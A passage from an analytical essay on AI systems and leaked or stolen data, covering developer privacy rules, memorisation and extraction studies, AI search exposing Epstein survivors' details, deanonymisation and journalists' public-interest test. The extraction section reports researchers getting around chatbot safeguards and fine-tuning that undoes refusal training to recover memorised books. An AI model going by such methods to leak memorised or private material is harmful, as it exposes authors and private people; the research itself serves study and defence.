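Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, includes individual privacy and the right to access information in an unordered list of values that Claude has to weigh. Under it, Claude should consider how likely and severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone consented, and how much difference Claude's help would make.

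OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about leaks, at least in emphasis. OpenAI doesn't consider a diagnosis already being online a reason to repeat it. Anthropic counts that availability in favour of answering, since its example of help that makes little difference is a request for freely available information, although the severity of the harm and the patient's lack of consent could easily outweigh it. Anthropic also warns, in a discussion of dangerous gases, that Claude shouldn't hand over clearly harmful instructions without hesitation just because a user could find them elsewhere.

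Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats how someone obtained information as a separate factor. OpenAI's privacy rule mentions leaks only to explain that they make no difference. Anthropic's list of factors for weighing harm doesn't include theft or breach of confidence. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says the company's training sources include datasets that other people have gathered and made openly available, and that some of the training material incidentally contains personal information.

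Since Claude usually can't check who a user is, Anthropic suggests that it imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. This gives different results for different stolen files. If 1,000 people upload the law-firm files and ask which companies the documents name, most are probably reporters, researchers or curious citizens. If 1,000 people upload the clinic's records and ask for the richest patients with embarrassing diagnoses, it is hard to think of many innocent reasons. Even if only five of them were blackmailers, the harm to their victims would outweigh the time saved for the other 995.

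That seems a better answer to the upload problem than OpenAI's presumption, because it lets the request itself count as evidence. It is also less predictable, since two similar requests might get different answers and a user who is refused can't point to a rule. OpenAI defends detailed rules on these grounds, arguing that a model rarely has the full details of a user's situation and that specific guidance makes its behaviour more consistent.

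### Sensitivity and origin

Critics can object that these rules are based on how sensitive information is, regardless of how it got out. A privacy rule wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving the manufacturer's stolen price list to a competitor, because the list contains no personal information. The competitor would then benefit from the hack, which is what people who argue from incentives want to prevent.

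The distinction also matters in Nissenbaum's theory. She describes a flow of information by five features. OpenAI's privacy rule is based on the subject and the type of information, with the recipient assumed to be an unknown member of the public. It leaves out the terms under which the information was transferred, which in her theory are what make theft wrong.

A defender can reply that a model often can't determine those terms. A reposted patient file may carry no sign that anyone stole it, but its text clearly describes someone's illness. For personal information, sensitivity is therefore a good substitute, and it protects people whose details got out by accident as well as those whose details hackers stole. The reply doesn't help with the price list. Developers could add a rule for well-known leaks of trade secrets, but they would then have to identify sources again, which the fourth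 position was supposed to avoid.

### Models that anyone can run

A refusal works only while the developer controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, run it privately and train it further. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 for teams that want to run and customise them on their own infrastructure. A user with the weights could fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and there would be no filter or monitoring team to block requests for whatever it had memorised.

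*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, answers the broader objection that capable open models make rules like OpenAI's pointless. Mowshowitz replies that a developer should want its own model to be safe to use and not to cause harm, whatever other people release. This is a good reply for a company that keeps its weights private. Even though someone else's open model may contain a patient's diagnosis, the company can still keep its own chatbot, with many millions of users, from being the easiest place to look it up.

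Limiting what a system says doesn't help a company that publishes the model's weights. Once other people have copies, the company can't take them back or add a rule later, so anything it doesn't want the model to reveal has to stay out of training. The fourth position therefore works only for hosted models, and even there it depends on the company's security, because private weights can leak.

### When having the data is the wrong

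Some people would object to the developer having the material at all, no matter how little its chatbot reveals. The objection is hardest to resist for images of child sexual abuse. Nobody would accept a company keeping a collection of them just because its system never displayed one. OpenAI's output rules are strictest for this kind of material. They forbid a model to produce sexual content involving minors, even when it is only transforming something a user supplied, but they can't make it acceptable to have collected the images.

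The novel raises a similar problem, because the wrong is in making the copy and the author's complaint doesn't depend on whether the chatbot ever quotes the book. For both kinds of material, the fourth position has to use some of the arguments for exclusion.

Supporters of the fourth position have a better answer for the clinic's records. The patients' main interest is that other people don't learn their diagnoses, and a trained model is not a person who might gossip about them or think less of them. However, the developer also has the training files, which its staff could read and hackers could steal again. The developer could delete those files after training, but if the model had memorised a patient's diagnosis, she would still depend on the refusals working every time, a risk she never agreed to take. How much this matters depends on how often refusals fail, which supporters can't settle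 by argument.

### Questions about powerful people

Broad refusals can also protect people who deserve scrutiny. OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception to its restrictions on sensitive personal data, and it lets models discuss public figures only when the information is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. Reports of a minister's secret bank account are very likely to harm the minister. A literal reading of the rule could therefore stop a chatbot from discussing the account, even though the law-firm employee leaked the files to reveal such information.

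OpenAI probably doesn't intend that. When it announced an earlier version of the rules in February 2025, it stressed that models should never give detailed instructions for violating someone's privacy but that no idea is inherently off limits to discuss. A reporter can also upload the files and have the model help her search them. The people who lose most are citizens who don't have the documents and want to know something no newspaper has printed.

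Developers could reduce that loss with a narrower rule that keeps an official's home address, health and family private, as it would anyone else's, but allows questions about what the official did in office or with public money. Some leaked documents are forged or altered, though, and a chatbot that relied on them could accuse an innocent person. Anthropic already says it doesn't want Claude to help with defamatory claims about real people.

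OpenAI asks models to support any personal data they provide with citations when possible. A developer could require citations for allegations against officials, so that its chatbot repeated only what a named publication had reported. Darnton similarly advises scholars to cite reputable journalists instead of the leaked documents. The chatbot could then tell millions of people what reporters had found without ever being the first to expose anyone.

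## Whether AI adds harm once the material is public

Keeping leaked data out of a chatbot, or stopping the chatbot from repeating it, takes effort and sometimes withholds useful information. That is worth doing only if the chatbot would otherwise leave somebody worse off. People who want leaks treated like other public data doubt that a chatbot adds harm once a hacker has already posted, for example, a clinic's records.

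A fair test of whether AI adds harm compares what happens when AI systems can use a file that is already online with what happens when they can't. AI could make things worse by reproducing the material for people who don't have it, making it easier to find, combining facts that were harmless separately, or keeping the material available after a takedown. Researchers have measured reproduction far more than the other three, mostly with books and email addresses rather than stolen files.

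### Reproducing the text

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can memorise individual items from a huge training collection, which many people at the time assumed would hardly happen. Of 1,800 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-2 that the researchers picked out as likely to be memorised, more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One output gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document.

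The same experiment gives some support to people who think reproduction does no harm. GPT-2 had learned from the public web, so anyone could find the extracted items with a search engine, as the researchers did to check their results. They still thought the contact details were a privacy problem. The person had posted them for a software project, and the model could give them out in any conversation. This is the argument from contextual integrity, which applies even when anyone could have looked the information up.

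Models memorise repeated text more often than text they see once because each exposure to a passage makes them slightly more likely to produce it. Later training on other text partly undoes this change, but the changes accumulate if the passage keeps coming up. Even the text that GPT-2 memorised from a single document had been repeated, because OpenAI trained the model on the whole collection about twelve times.

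*Hubble* tested this by adding biographies, dialogues and book passages to models' training data, with the number of copies of each chosen at random from zero to 256. Memorisation depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole collection, so models memorised a single mention of a password better when the collection was small. They could also forget text that appeared early in training and never came up again. If this holds for commercial models, which learn from trillions of tokens, they are fairly unlikely to memorise a patient file that a crawler saved once. They are more likely to memorise a leak that hundreds of sites have copied, unless the developer removes the duplicates. Fine-tuning may work differently. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency poorly predicted which personal details a model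 memorised.

A pretrained model is most likely to repeat leaked text that was already widely copied online, which limits how much harm the model adds by reproducing it.

Recent measurements are more careful than those of 2020. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo 2 32B, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 comparable passages from after its training data ended. They gave the model the start of each passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the right 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. It did so for 0.74 per cent of the passages it had seen and, by their estimate, no more than about 0.04 per cent of those it had not. When they asked for only ten tokens, the figures were 7.54 and 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation at that length can be explained without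 the model having seen the text.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights on email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, in 32 languages. Given the text that came just before each item, the largest model correctly completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. Most of the successes came where that text contained strong clues, such as the person's name and employer, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Without such clues, the rate fell to almost zero. A chatbot that supplies Jane Doe's work email may therefore have guessed it from her name, in which case excluding a leaked staff list wouldn't stop it.

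Those models are small and fairly old, but Google's tests on newer ones also found little. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) both report finding no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorised, even though Google's detection tool tends to flag too much. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that memorisation fell from one generation of Google's Gemma models to the next. Google detected none in a version trained with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one example can change the model.

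These results are reassuring about addresses and phone numbers on ordinary web pages, but less so about a patient's diagnosis, because Google's tests looked for long matching passages. A model could pass them and still associate a particular woman with HIV. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found this kind of link in fine-tuned models.

However, a model can memorise much of a famous book. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on books from Books3, a collection of pirated copies that Meta had used in training. To account for prose the model could predict without having memorised it, they compared each book with a later one by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* but practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a less famous novel in the same collection. Much of the memorised text would be very hard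 to extract. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, and some memorised passages were so unlikely to appear that producing them could take longer than the age of the universe.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that open models lack. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four chatbots in August and September 2025, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. For most of the other books, they recovered 10 per cent or less. The settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. The researchers had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on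 Gemini or Grok. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Making it easier to find

A fact can be public and still be hard to find. American lawyers call the protection this gives people "practical obscurity", a phrase from *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist had asked the FBI for its record of Charles Medico's arrests and convictions. Medico's family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Any convictions would already have been in public courthouse files, but the Supreme Court still let the FBI withhold the record, reasoning that searching courthouses across the country is very different from reading a summary kept in one place.

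The case was about what the government has to release, so it doesn't bind AI developers. But its reasoning contradicts the claim that public information can't become more public. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in 2014, when it held that Google could have to remove links to a Spanish newspaper's old notices about a man's debts from search results for his name, even though the newspaper had published them lawfully.

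Stolen databases are often more obscure than courthouse files. The clinic's records might be a compressed archive on a little-known forum, with patients' names in one table and numerical codes for their diagnoses in another. A professional blackmailer can find and decode them. The patient's neighbour or employer almost certainly wouldn't try, but might well type her name into a chatbot. If the chatbot can search the archive and read the tables, it can reveal her diagnosis to the people whose knowledge of it could hurt her most.

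How much of this harm comes from AI depends on what ordinary search engines already reveal. If a search for the patient's name brings up a readable page about her illness, a chatbot that summarises the page adds little harm. It adds much more when her illness is mentioned deep in a long document that doesn't appear from the search results to be about her.

The best-documented dispute over whether AI adds harm once material is public concerns the victims of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A 2025 law required the US Justice Department to release its records on Epstein and to redact the victims' names and private information. The department released more than 3 million pages, and some of the redactions failed. The exposed information meets the definition of data of illicit origin because its disclosure was unintended, even though no one broke in or leaked anything.

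In March 2026 an Epstein survivor filed a class action against the Justice Department and Google over the release of survivors' private information. According to Gizmodo's *Epstein Victims Sue Google, Claim AI Mode Exposed Personal Information*, the complaint says that people who searched for victims' names in AI Mode, Google's AI search feature, got their full names, contact details, home cities and connection to Epstein. AI Mode also produced a link that opened an email to the plaintiff. The Justice Department had by then withdrawn the information, and the plaintiff says she had repeatedly asked Google to act. CP24's *Epstein survivors sue Justice Department and Google over release of private information* (2026) quotes the complaint, which says strangers called and emailed survivors, threatened them and accused them of conspiring with Epstein.

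If these allegations are accurate, AI Mode turned a few badly redacted pages among millions into an answer about a named woman. The allegations don't establish how much of the harassment AI Mode caused. Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* reports the suit's claim that unredacted copies were still on other public websites and that Google had indexed and cached the material. Some callers may therefore have used ordinary search or read the documents themselves.

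The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity gave no information about the victims in similar repeated tests. The comparison is rough, because the plaintiff's lawyers ran or chose the tests and the other systems may have refused to answer or may never have found the pages. Either way, the result suggests that exposing the victims was avoidable and that a search product can be useful without doing so. By August 2026 the case also involved xAI, the developer of Grok. Law360's *DOJ Says Revealing Epstein Survivor IDs Wasn't Intentional* reports that the Justice Department, Google and xAI had asked the court to dismiss claims over the disclosure of more than 100 survivors' details, arguing that it wasn't wilful.

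### Joining scattered facts

The FBI's record on Medico would have been sensitive partly because it brought separate events together. AI systems can similarly combine what people write online, including under false names.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI agent with internet access identified users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in interviews run by Anthropic, given only pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The paper compares this to hours of work by a dedicated human investigator. In other tests, the system had to work out which accounts in two collections belonged to the same person. At its best, it found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of them.

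Suppose 1,000 people have an account in both collections. At that rate, the system would correctly match 680 of them and make about 76 wrong matches. Wrong matches can also do harm, because someone may be blamed for a stranger's posts.

The paper concludes that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That seems right for people who have written a lot in public, but the tests don't cover people with only a few short posts. One test also made each pair by splitting one Reddit user's history in two, which may have made matching easier than it would be across unrelated sites.

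Leaked data makes this kind of matching easier because it often contains exact links. An email address in the password dump may also appear in a stolen dating-site database, and a private message may mention the writer's employer. Matching also weakens the practice of replacing names with codes, a safeguard that research committees rely on. Waldek and colleagues replaced extremists' usernames this way, but a capable system might recognise some of the writers from their posts.

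On the other hand, the systems in these experiments didn't need stolen data. A developer that excluded every leak would still have a system able to unmask people from their own public posts. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict the system's use for identifying people, whatever the source of the text. Excluding leaks would only remove the most sensitive facts from the profiles the system could build.

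### Outlasting a takedown

If the forum deletes the clinic's records, retrieval eventually stops finding them there, but a model that memorised a diagnosis during training still has it.

In December 2020 the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company had built it from private messages that people had submitted to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations. Users soon noticed that Lee Luda was giving out names and addresses that seemed to come from real chats, and Scatter Lab withdrew it within weeks. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won. The regulator found, among other violations, that Scatter Lab had kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

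The case shows that people can lose control of their words once a developer has a copy, but these chats had never been public, so it doesn't show that AI adds harm to a leak. Scatter Lab's problem was easy to fix in one respect, because Lee Luda drew its replies from a stored collection of real sentences, which the company could delete. Nobody can delete a sentence from a modern model's weights that simply, and how well unlearning works is a separate technical question.

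The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission published the Enron emails in 2003, while investigating the collapsed energy company, and they later became part of the Pile, a public collection of training data. The release was lawful, but the emails resemble a leak in that the employees who wrote them didn't expect strangers to read them.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, used them to study whether retrieval, which gives a model other documents to answer from, stops it from revealing what it memorised. They ran 200 ten-turn conversations for each set-up, using three older open models trained on the Pile, and looked for some 192,000 real email addresses and phone numbers. The documents available for retrieval contained none of these. They counted a detail as leaked only if it wasn't already in the text given to the model, which ruled out 29 to 53 per cent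 of the apparent leaks in the main experiment.

Retrieval reduced leaks by 74 to 83 per cent when the system discarded earlier turns of the conversation, but by only 26 to 38 per cent when it kept them, as most chatbots do. Random passages produced much of the same effect as retrieved ones, so the extra text mattered more than its content. With retrieval on, the models revealed 3.6 to 4.9 times as many details when earlier turns were kept as when they were discarded. An audit using one question at a time could therefore miss many of the leaks. The models lacked the refusal training of a commercial chatbot, so the figures don't predict what ChatGPT or Claude would reveal.

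Refusal training hides memorised text but doesn't necessarily remove it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, asked GPT-4o for excerpts from 81 books, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. After being fine-tuned on different books, GPT-4o and two other models produced some exact passages of more than 460 words. Similarly, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced books readily, the chat version hardly did, and fine-tuning the chat version brought most of the text back.

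Liu and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book, but that figure is unreliable. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts matches as short as five words, collected over 100 attempts at each excerpt, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words. The prompts may also have revealed some of the wording. In the tests where the models were fine-tuned on other authors' work, about three quarters of the words counted were in runs of five to nine. But Cooper accepts that the longest passages are genuine and that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, which is enough to show that memorised text survives refusal training.

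Persistence has limits because companies retire their models. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the company. If the next model's training data leaves out the clinic's records, the patient's exposure through that company ends. But people can keep using downloaded weights indefinitely, and a developer that reuses its old training data will repeat the problem.

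### How much AI adds in each case

AI reproducing the book currently adds almost nothing to the harm piracy does to the novelist. Anyone who wants a free copy can get one from the pirate site in a minute, which is easier than extracting a version with errors and gaps from a chatbot. Cooper also warns that evidence of memorisation doesn't by itself show that a model's output could replace the book. The harm would grow if a popular chatbot recited whole chapters on request, because many of its users would never visit a pirate site. The novelist may also lose sales to machine-written thrillers, but that would happen even if the developer had paid for its copy.

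A chatbot also adds almost no harm when it repeats what newspapers have reported about a minister's offshore company, or quotes a diplomatic cable that everyone interested has read. It adds more when it exposes a private client of the law firm who appears once in a spreadsheet that no reporter mentioned. Searching for that client by name would reveal information that the press coverage had not.

With the password dump, most of the harm comes from criminals who already have the list and the tools to use it. A model that recited one customer's password would add almost no harm once the shopping site had made everyone reset their passwords. The email addresses stay useful for longer because they show who had an account. That would matter little for a shop but a great deal for a site like Ashley Madison, especially if an AI system could connect the address to a name and a workplace.

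The risk to the clinic's patients depends mostly on how the records enter the AI system. Training on records that appeared once among trillions of tokens probably adds little risk for any one patient. Letting the system search the records by name is far more dangerous, because the model doesn't need to have memorised them, and people who would never have opened the archive can get the information by asking. A developer with limited time should therefore block the records from retrieval before trying to remove them from training data.

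AI can add the most harm when the leaked material is an intimate image. Every new viewer hurts the person shown, so making the image easier to find does serious harm even if thousands of people have already seen it. Image generators can also make new pictures. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed class action that accuses xAI of knowingly letting Grok create sexual images of people without their consent, including images of child abuse. The suit also accuses xAI of training Grok on those outputs to generate more. The court has yet to test these claims, but removing the original photograph could not stop the process they describe.

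## Whether journalism's public-interest test can be applied to AI

Letting an AI system use a leaked file may do enough good to justify some harm. Journalists have for decades used a public-interest test to judge whether the value of disclosure to the public outweighs the harm to the people affected, and newspapers regularly apply it to documents taken without permission. AI developers could use the same test, but only if they or their systems can do the work this judgement requires.

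### What a newsroom does with a leak

Newsrooms have no common code for leaks, but editors describe much the same routine. They check that a document is genuine, usually by asking people who would know, and decide whether it matters to the public. They leave out details that would hurt bystanders. They also ask who supplied the document and why, and tell readers how they got it.

In the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *Received Hacked Info?* (2024), senior editors discuss these steps. Kathleen Carroll, a former executive editor of the Associated Press, said she would negotiate with an anonymous source to learn where a document came from and why the source was leaking it. Stephen Adler, a former editor-in-chief of Reuters, noted that a reporter can refuse a document from someone who won't give a name. The panel largely agreed that a source's motive should count but not be decisive. Jacob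 Weisberg, who chairs the Committee to Protect Journalists, wanted more caution when a hostile government is trying to influence an election. Ben Smith, who used to edit BuzzFeed News, would judge Iran's motives on the same spectrum as any other source's.

The best-known written guidance is Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation*, by Janine Zacharia, a journalist, and Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official. They accept that newsrooms will report newsworthy hacked material, and focus on how to do so responsibly. They recommend a written playbook, a repeatable process for the whole newsroom, and a commitment from senior leaders to make it work. Marty Baron, then executive editor of The Washington Post, sent his staff a link to the guidelines weeks before the 2020 election, according to Stanford Journalism Program's *Stanford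 playbook outlines how journalists can avoid spreading disinformation*.

Some people think this advice makes journalists too timid. *Here's how NYT, WaPo deliberately betrayed Daniel Ellsberg and real journalism* (2023), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, attacks the guide for telling reporters that "authentication alone is not enough" to run a story. But no newspaper prints every genuine document it receives, so the dispute is over how much a document's origin should matter.

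### Two Supreme Court rulings

American law gives publishers a lot of room to make these decisions. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to a New York Times reporter in March 1971, and the newspaper worked on them for three months before publishing its first article. The government then asked the courts to stop the Times and The Washington Post from publishing more. The Times argued that it had printed part of a historical record, with no sailing dates of troop ships, plans for future operations or data on weapons (Kobrick, 2019, *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*).

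In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, holding that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying a ban in advance. The decision did not settle what could happen after publication, and Kobrick notes that several justices thought prosecutors might still charge the newspapers under the espionage laws.

Thirty years later, in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a penalty after publication. Someone had illegally intercepted a phone call in which two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union discussed pay negotiations, and a radio host had played the tape on air. The Court accepted that the broadcast violated wiretapping laws but held that the First Amendment protected it, because the broadcasters had played no part in the interception, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and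 the conversation was a matter of public concern.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote separately to stress that the holding was narrow. He pointed out that the call included a threat of physical harm to others, which made it a matter of unusual public concern. Without their two votes, only four of the nine justices would have backed the ruling, so it is risky to read the case as a general licence to publish stolen material.

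An AI developer whose crawler picks up the law-firm files could probably claim the first two facts, and also the third where the files show what officials did with public money. It couldn't claim the third for the clinic's records, because a private patient's diagnosis is not a matter of public concern. The protection thus depends on what each disclosure is about, which a developer that copies everything it finds hasn't checked. Both cases also concerned publication and didn't address copying files to train a model, which raises separate questions under copyright and data-protection law.

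### How newsrooms have applied the test

The Panama Papers are the strongest example of the test working. The leak contained over 11.5 million documents from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) worked through them with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German newspaper, and more than 100 other news organisations, and in 2016 the partners ran hundreds of stories. ICIJ later released a searchable database of offshore companies and the people connected to them, but kept back emails, passports and bank records.

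The Panama Papers had large effects. According to ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers*, Iceland's prime minister resigned after protests, and Pakistan's Supreme Court removed Nawaz Sharif as prime minister in 2017. New Zealand tightened its trust laws, and the number of foreign trusts registered there fell by 75 per cent. ICIJ estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion that it can attribute directly to the investigation. IFC Review's *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes* gives a higher figure from a year earlier, $1.86 billion in taxes and fines reported by two dozen tax agencies. ICIJ compiled both totals but probably counted different things in each.

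Some of that money can't be credited to selective publication, because Denmark and Germany bought copies of the leaked files and their tax investigators could read documents that the newspapers had never printed. But the resignations and the new laws followed public reporting, and the public didn't need to see the passports or the bank statements for those to happen.

Coverage of hacked material in the 2016 US presidential election went much worse. Russian hackers stole emails from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published them. The emails were largely genuine, so authentication wasn't the main problem. Lawfare's *How to Report on Hacks and Disinformation* describes mainstream reporters rushing to write about them without adequately explaining how they were obtained. Some of the coverage was trivial. ABC News' *News outlets were leaked insider material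 from the Trump campaign* recalls that Vox wrote about Podesta's advice on making risotto. It also cites a finding by Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communications professor who wrote a book about the hack, that some outlets made the material look more damaging to Clinton than it was.

Journalists later took some of the blame. In a New York Times article on the hack, Scott Shane called the American press a "de facto instrument" of Russian intelligence. He told Columbia Journalism Review that he had expected his editors to question the line, but nobody did. Sullivan (2019) reports that BuzzFeed News revised its standards to cover hacked material and the intentions behind it.

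The Intercept's *On WikiLeaks, Journalism, and Privacy* (2016) argued that refusing to report stolen material because it rewards theft "would destroy much of investigative journalism", including the stories based on Ellsberg's documents. Zelinsky's *Foreign Cyber Attacks and the American Press* instead urges the media to stop reprinting hacked material. The Intercept's case against a blanket ban is stronger, but its examples are leaks by insiders who wanted to expose their own government. A foreign state choosing which candidate's emails to release is a different kind of source.

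In 2024, someone using the name "Robert" sent Politico, The New York Times and The Washington Post internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign, including a 271-page report on JD Vance's weaknesses as a running mate. The campaign blamed Iranian hackers. Two people confirmed to Politico that the documents were authentic. Robert advised Politico's reporters not to be curious when they asked where he got them.

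All three outlets reported the apparent hack and described the documents only in broad terms. A Politico spokesman told ABC News that the origin of the documents was more newsworthy than their contents. Jamieson approved of this approach because the newsrooms couldn't be sure who was using them. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at ProPublica, thought they had "overlearned the lesson of 2016" because the leaked report might have shown which of Vance's past statements worried the campaign most. The Bulwark's *The Case for Publishing the Hacked Trump Documents* called a campaign's opinion of its own candidate "inherently newsworthy".

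After the newspapers withheld the report, the independent journalist Ken Klippenstein published it in full on the newsletter platform Substack in September 2024. X suspended him because the document included Vance's home addresses and most of his Social Security number. A web crawler that visited the page would have collected the report and these personal details, regardless of what Politico's editors had decided.

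### Twitter's rule against hacked material

Twitter's attempt to enforce a rule about stolen documents across its platform is the closest precedent for what AI developers might do. Dorsey (2020), in *Testimony of Jack Dorsey*, told the Senate that the company created its hacked-materials policy in 2018, after talking to the US government about foreign attempts to manipulate voters. By 2020 the policy barred users from posting hacked content or linking to it. They could still discuss a hack and share reporting about it, as long as the reporting didn't include the hacked material.

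On October 14, 2020, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that allegedly belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2021), Twitter's staff decided that hackers might have obtained the emails, and saw that the article displayed private email addresses and phone numbers. Twitter blocked links to the story and stopped people who had already shared it from tweeting until they deleted the link.

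There was little evidence of hacking. Federal agencies had warned Twitter to expect a hack-and-leak operation, in which hackers steal documents and release them to influence events, and had passed on rumours that it would involve Hunter Biden. Yoel Roth, whose team reviewed the story, later testified that it had at first looked like the Russian operation of 2016, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Twitter ‘Made a Mistake’ Censoring Hunter Biden Story, Ex-Safety Chief Tells Congress*. The Post said that the laptop came from a repair shop. The commission, which found no reason to believe that Twitter had broken election law, wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear whether the emails counted as hacked under Twitter's policy. Federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024.

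Twitter changed its policy within two days. Wagner (2020) reported in *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm* that it would now remove hacked content only when hackers or people working with them shared it directly. It might add a label about the source to other posts. The link stayed blocked a little longer because of the phone numbers and email addresses. Dwoskin reported in *Twitter issues policy reversal that blocked report about Joe Biden's son* that Twitter then allowed the link, saying the information had already spread widely.

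Dorsey admitted that Twitter had been wrong, and Mediaite's *Jack Dorsey Tells Senate Decision to Censor New York Post* reports that he also accepted that the block had drawn more attention to the story. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by guessing from a document's appearance that it was stolen. People noticed Twitter's block within hours because their posts failed, and their complaints forced a correction. A developer that silently dropped the same article from its training data would probably draw less attention to it, but hardly anyone would know to complain.

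Critics also accused Twitter of bias because it had not blocked a New York Times story about Trump's leaked tax returns. The commission accepted Twitter's explanation that the Times had discussed the returns without reproducing them. That is consistent with the policy, but it is odd to block a newspaper for showing readers its evidence and not for asking them to trust its summary.

### Which steps an AI system can perform

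*Authentication* is largely beyond the automated pipeline that prepares text for pretraining. The software can compare copies of a document and discard text from sites known for fakes, but it can't question the people who worked on a document. A well-written forgery would pass most filters. A retrieval system can't authenticate a document either, but it can check whether someone else has, and tell the user, for example, that Politico confirmed the documents through two people who worked on the Vance report. If no reputable outlet has checked a document, the system could say so or decline to rely on it.

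*Judging importance* is also hard, because a pretraining pipeline filters data before anyone has asked a question, and the results last as long as the model does. A classifier could sort the clearest cases, such as separating pages about officials' conduct from pages about private illness. But Eisinger and Politico's editors disagreed about the same 271 pages, so there may be no agreed answers to train it on. Importance is easier to judge in retrieval, which happens after someone asks a question. A question about whether a minister declared an offshore company is a reason to look at the relevant part of the law-firm files, but not at the rest.

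Readers benefit when newspapers disagree about what to publish, because one may print what another wrongly held back. A developer's rule applies to every user of its system, so a mistaken judgement built into a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users matters more than the same mistake by one editor. This is a reason for developers to explain their rules and let outsiders challenge them.

*Protecting bystanders* is the step that suits software best, at least for details with a recognisable form. A program can strip phone numbers from millions of pages faster than any newsroom could, but it has more trouble telling who is a bystander. A spreadsheet in the law-firm files may list both a minister and a receptionist, and only someone who understands the story knows which name belongs in it. Newsrooms get this wrong too. Substack's *Journalists must be free to publish leaked documents* recounts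 that in 2016 the mainstream press quoted some of the emails the journalist Judd Legum had written to Podesta. When Robert offered Legum the Trump files eight years later, he didn't publish them.

*The source's motive* is almost impossible for a crawler to detect, because it collects a web page without learning about the person behind it. By the time anyone could ask why a document is there, the crawler has already copied it. This makes AI systems attractive to a state that wants to spread stolen documents, because it no longer has to persuade an editor. Retrieval works somewhat better after investigators have identified the hackers, because the answer can include their findings. But there may be no findings in the first days after a release, when a hack-and-leak operation may do most of its damage. Zacharia and Grotto warn that checking unclear provenance takes time even for reporters, who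 are under pressure to publish first. A developer could follow their advice to slow down by keeping newly released dumps out of search results until someone has examined them.

Pretraining fails most clearly at *telling readers how the material was obtained*. Ben Smith gave the panel an example from 2017, when BuzzFeed News posted the Steele dossier, a collection of claims about Trump and Russia, as a PDF and linked to an article saying that the claims were unverified. "But then the PDF takes on a life of its own," he said. Similarly, a model may learn a claim from one page in its training data and never connect it to the warning on another. Developers could attach a note about the source to each document before training, but the model might still repeat the claim without the note.

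A retrieval system can name its source in the answer and, if it has the information, add a warning that hackers stole the document. But if the model receives only the best-matching passages, a user who asks about one allegation in the document could get the allegation without the warning. A simple fix is to store the warning with every passage.

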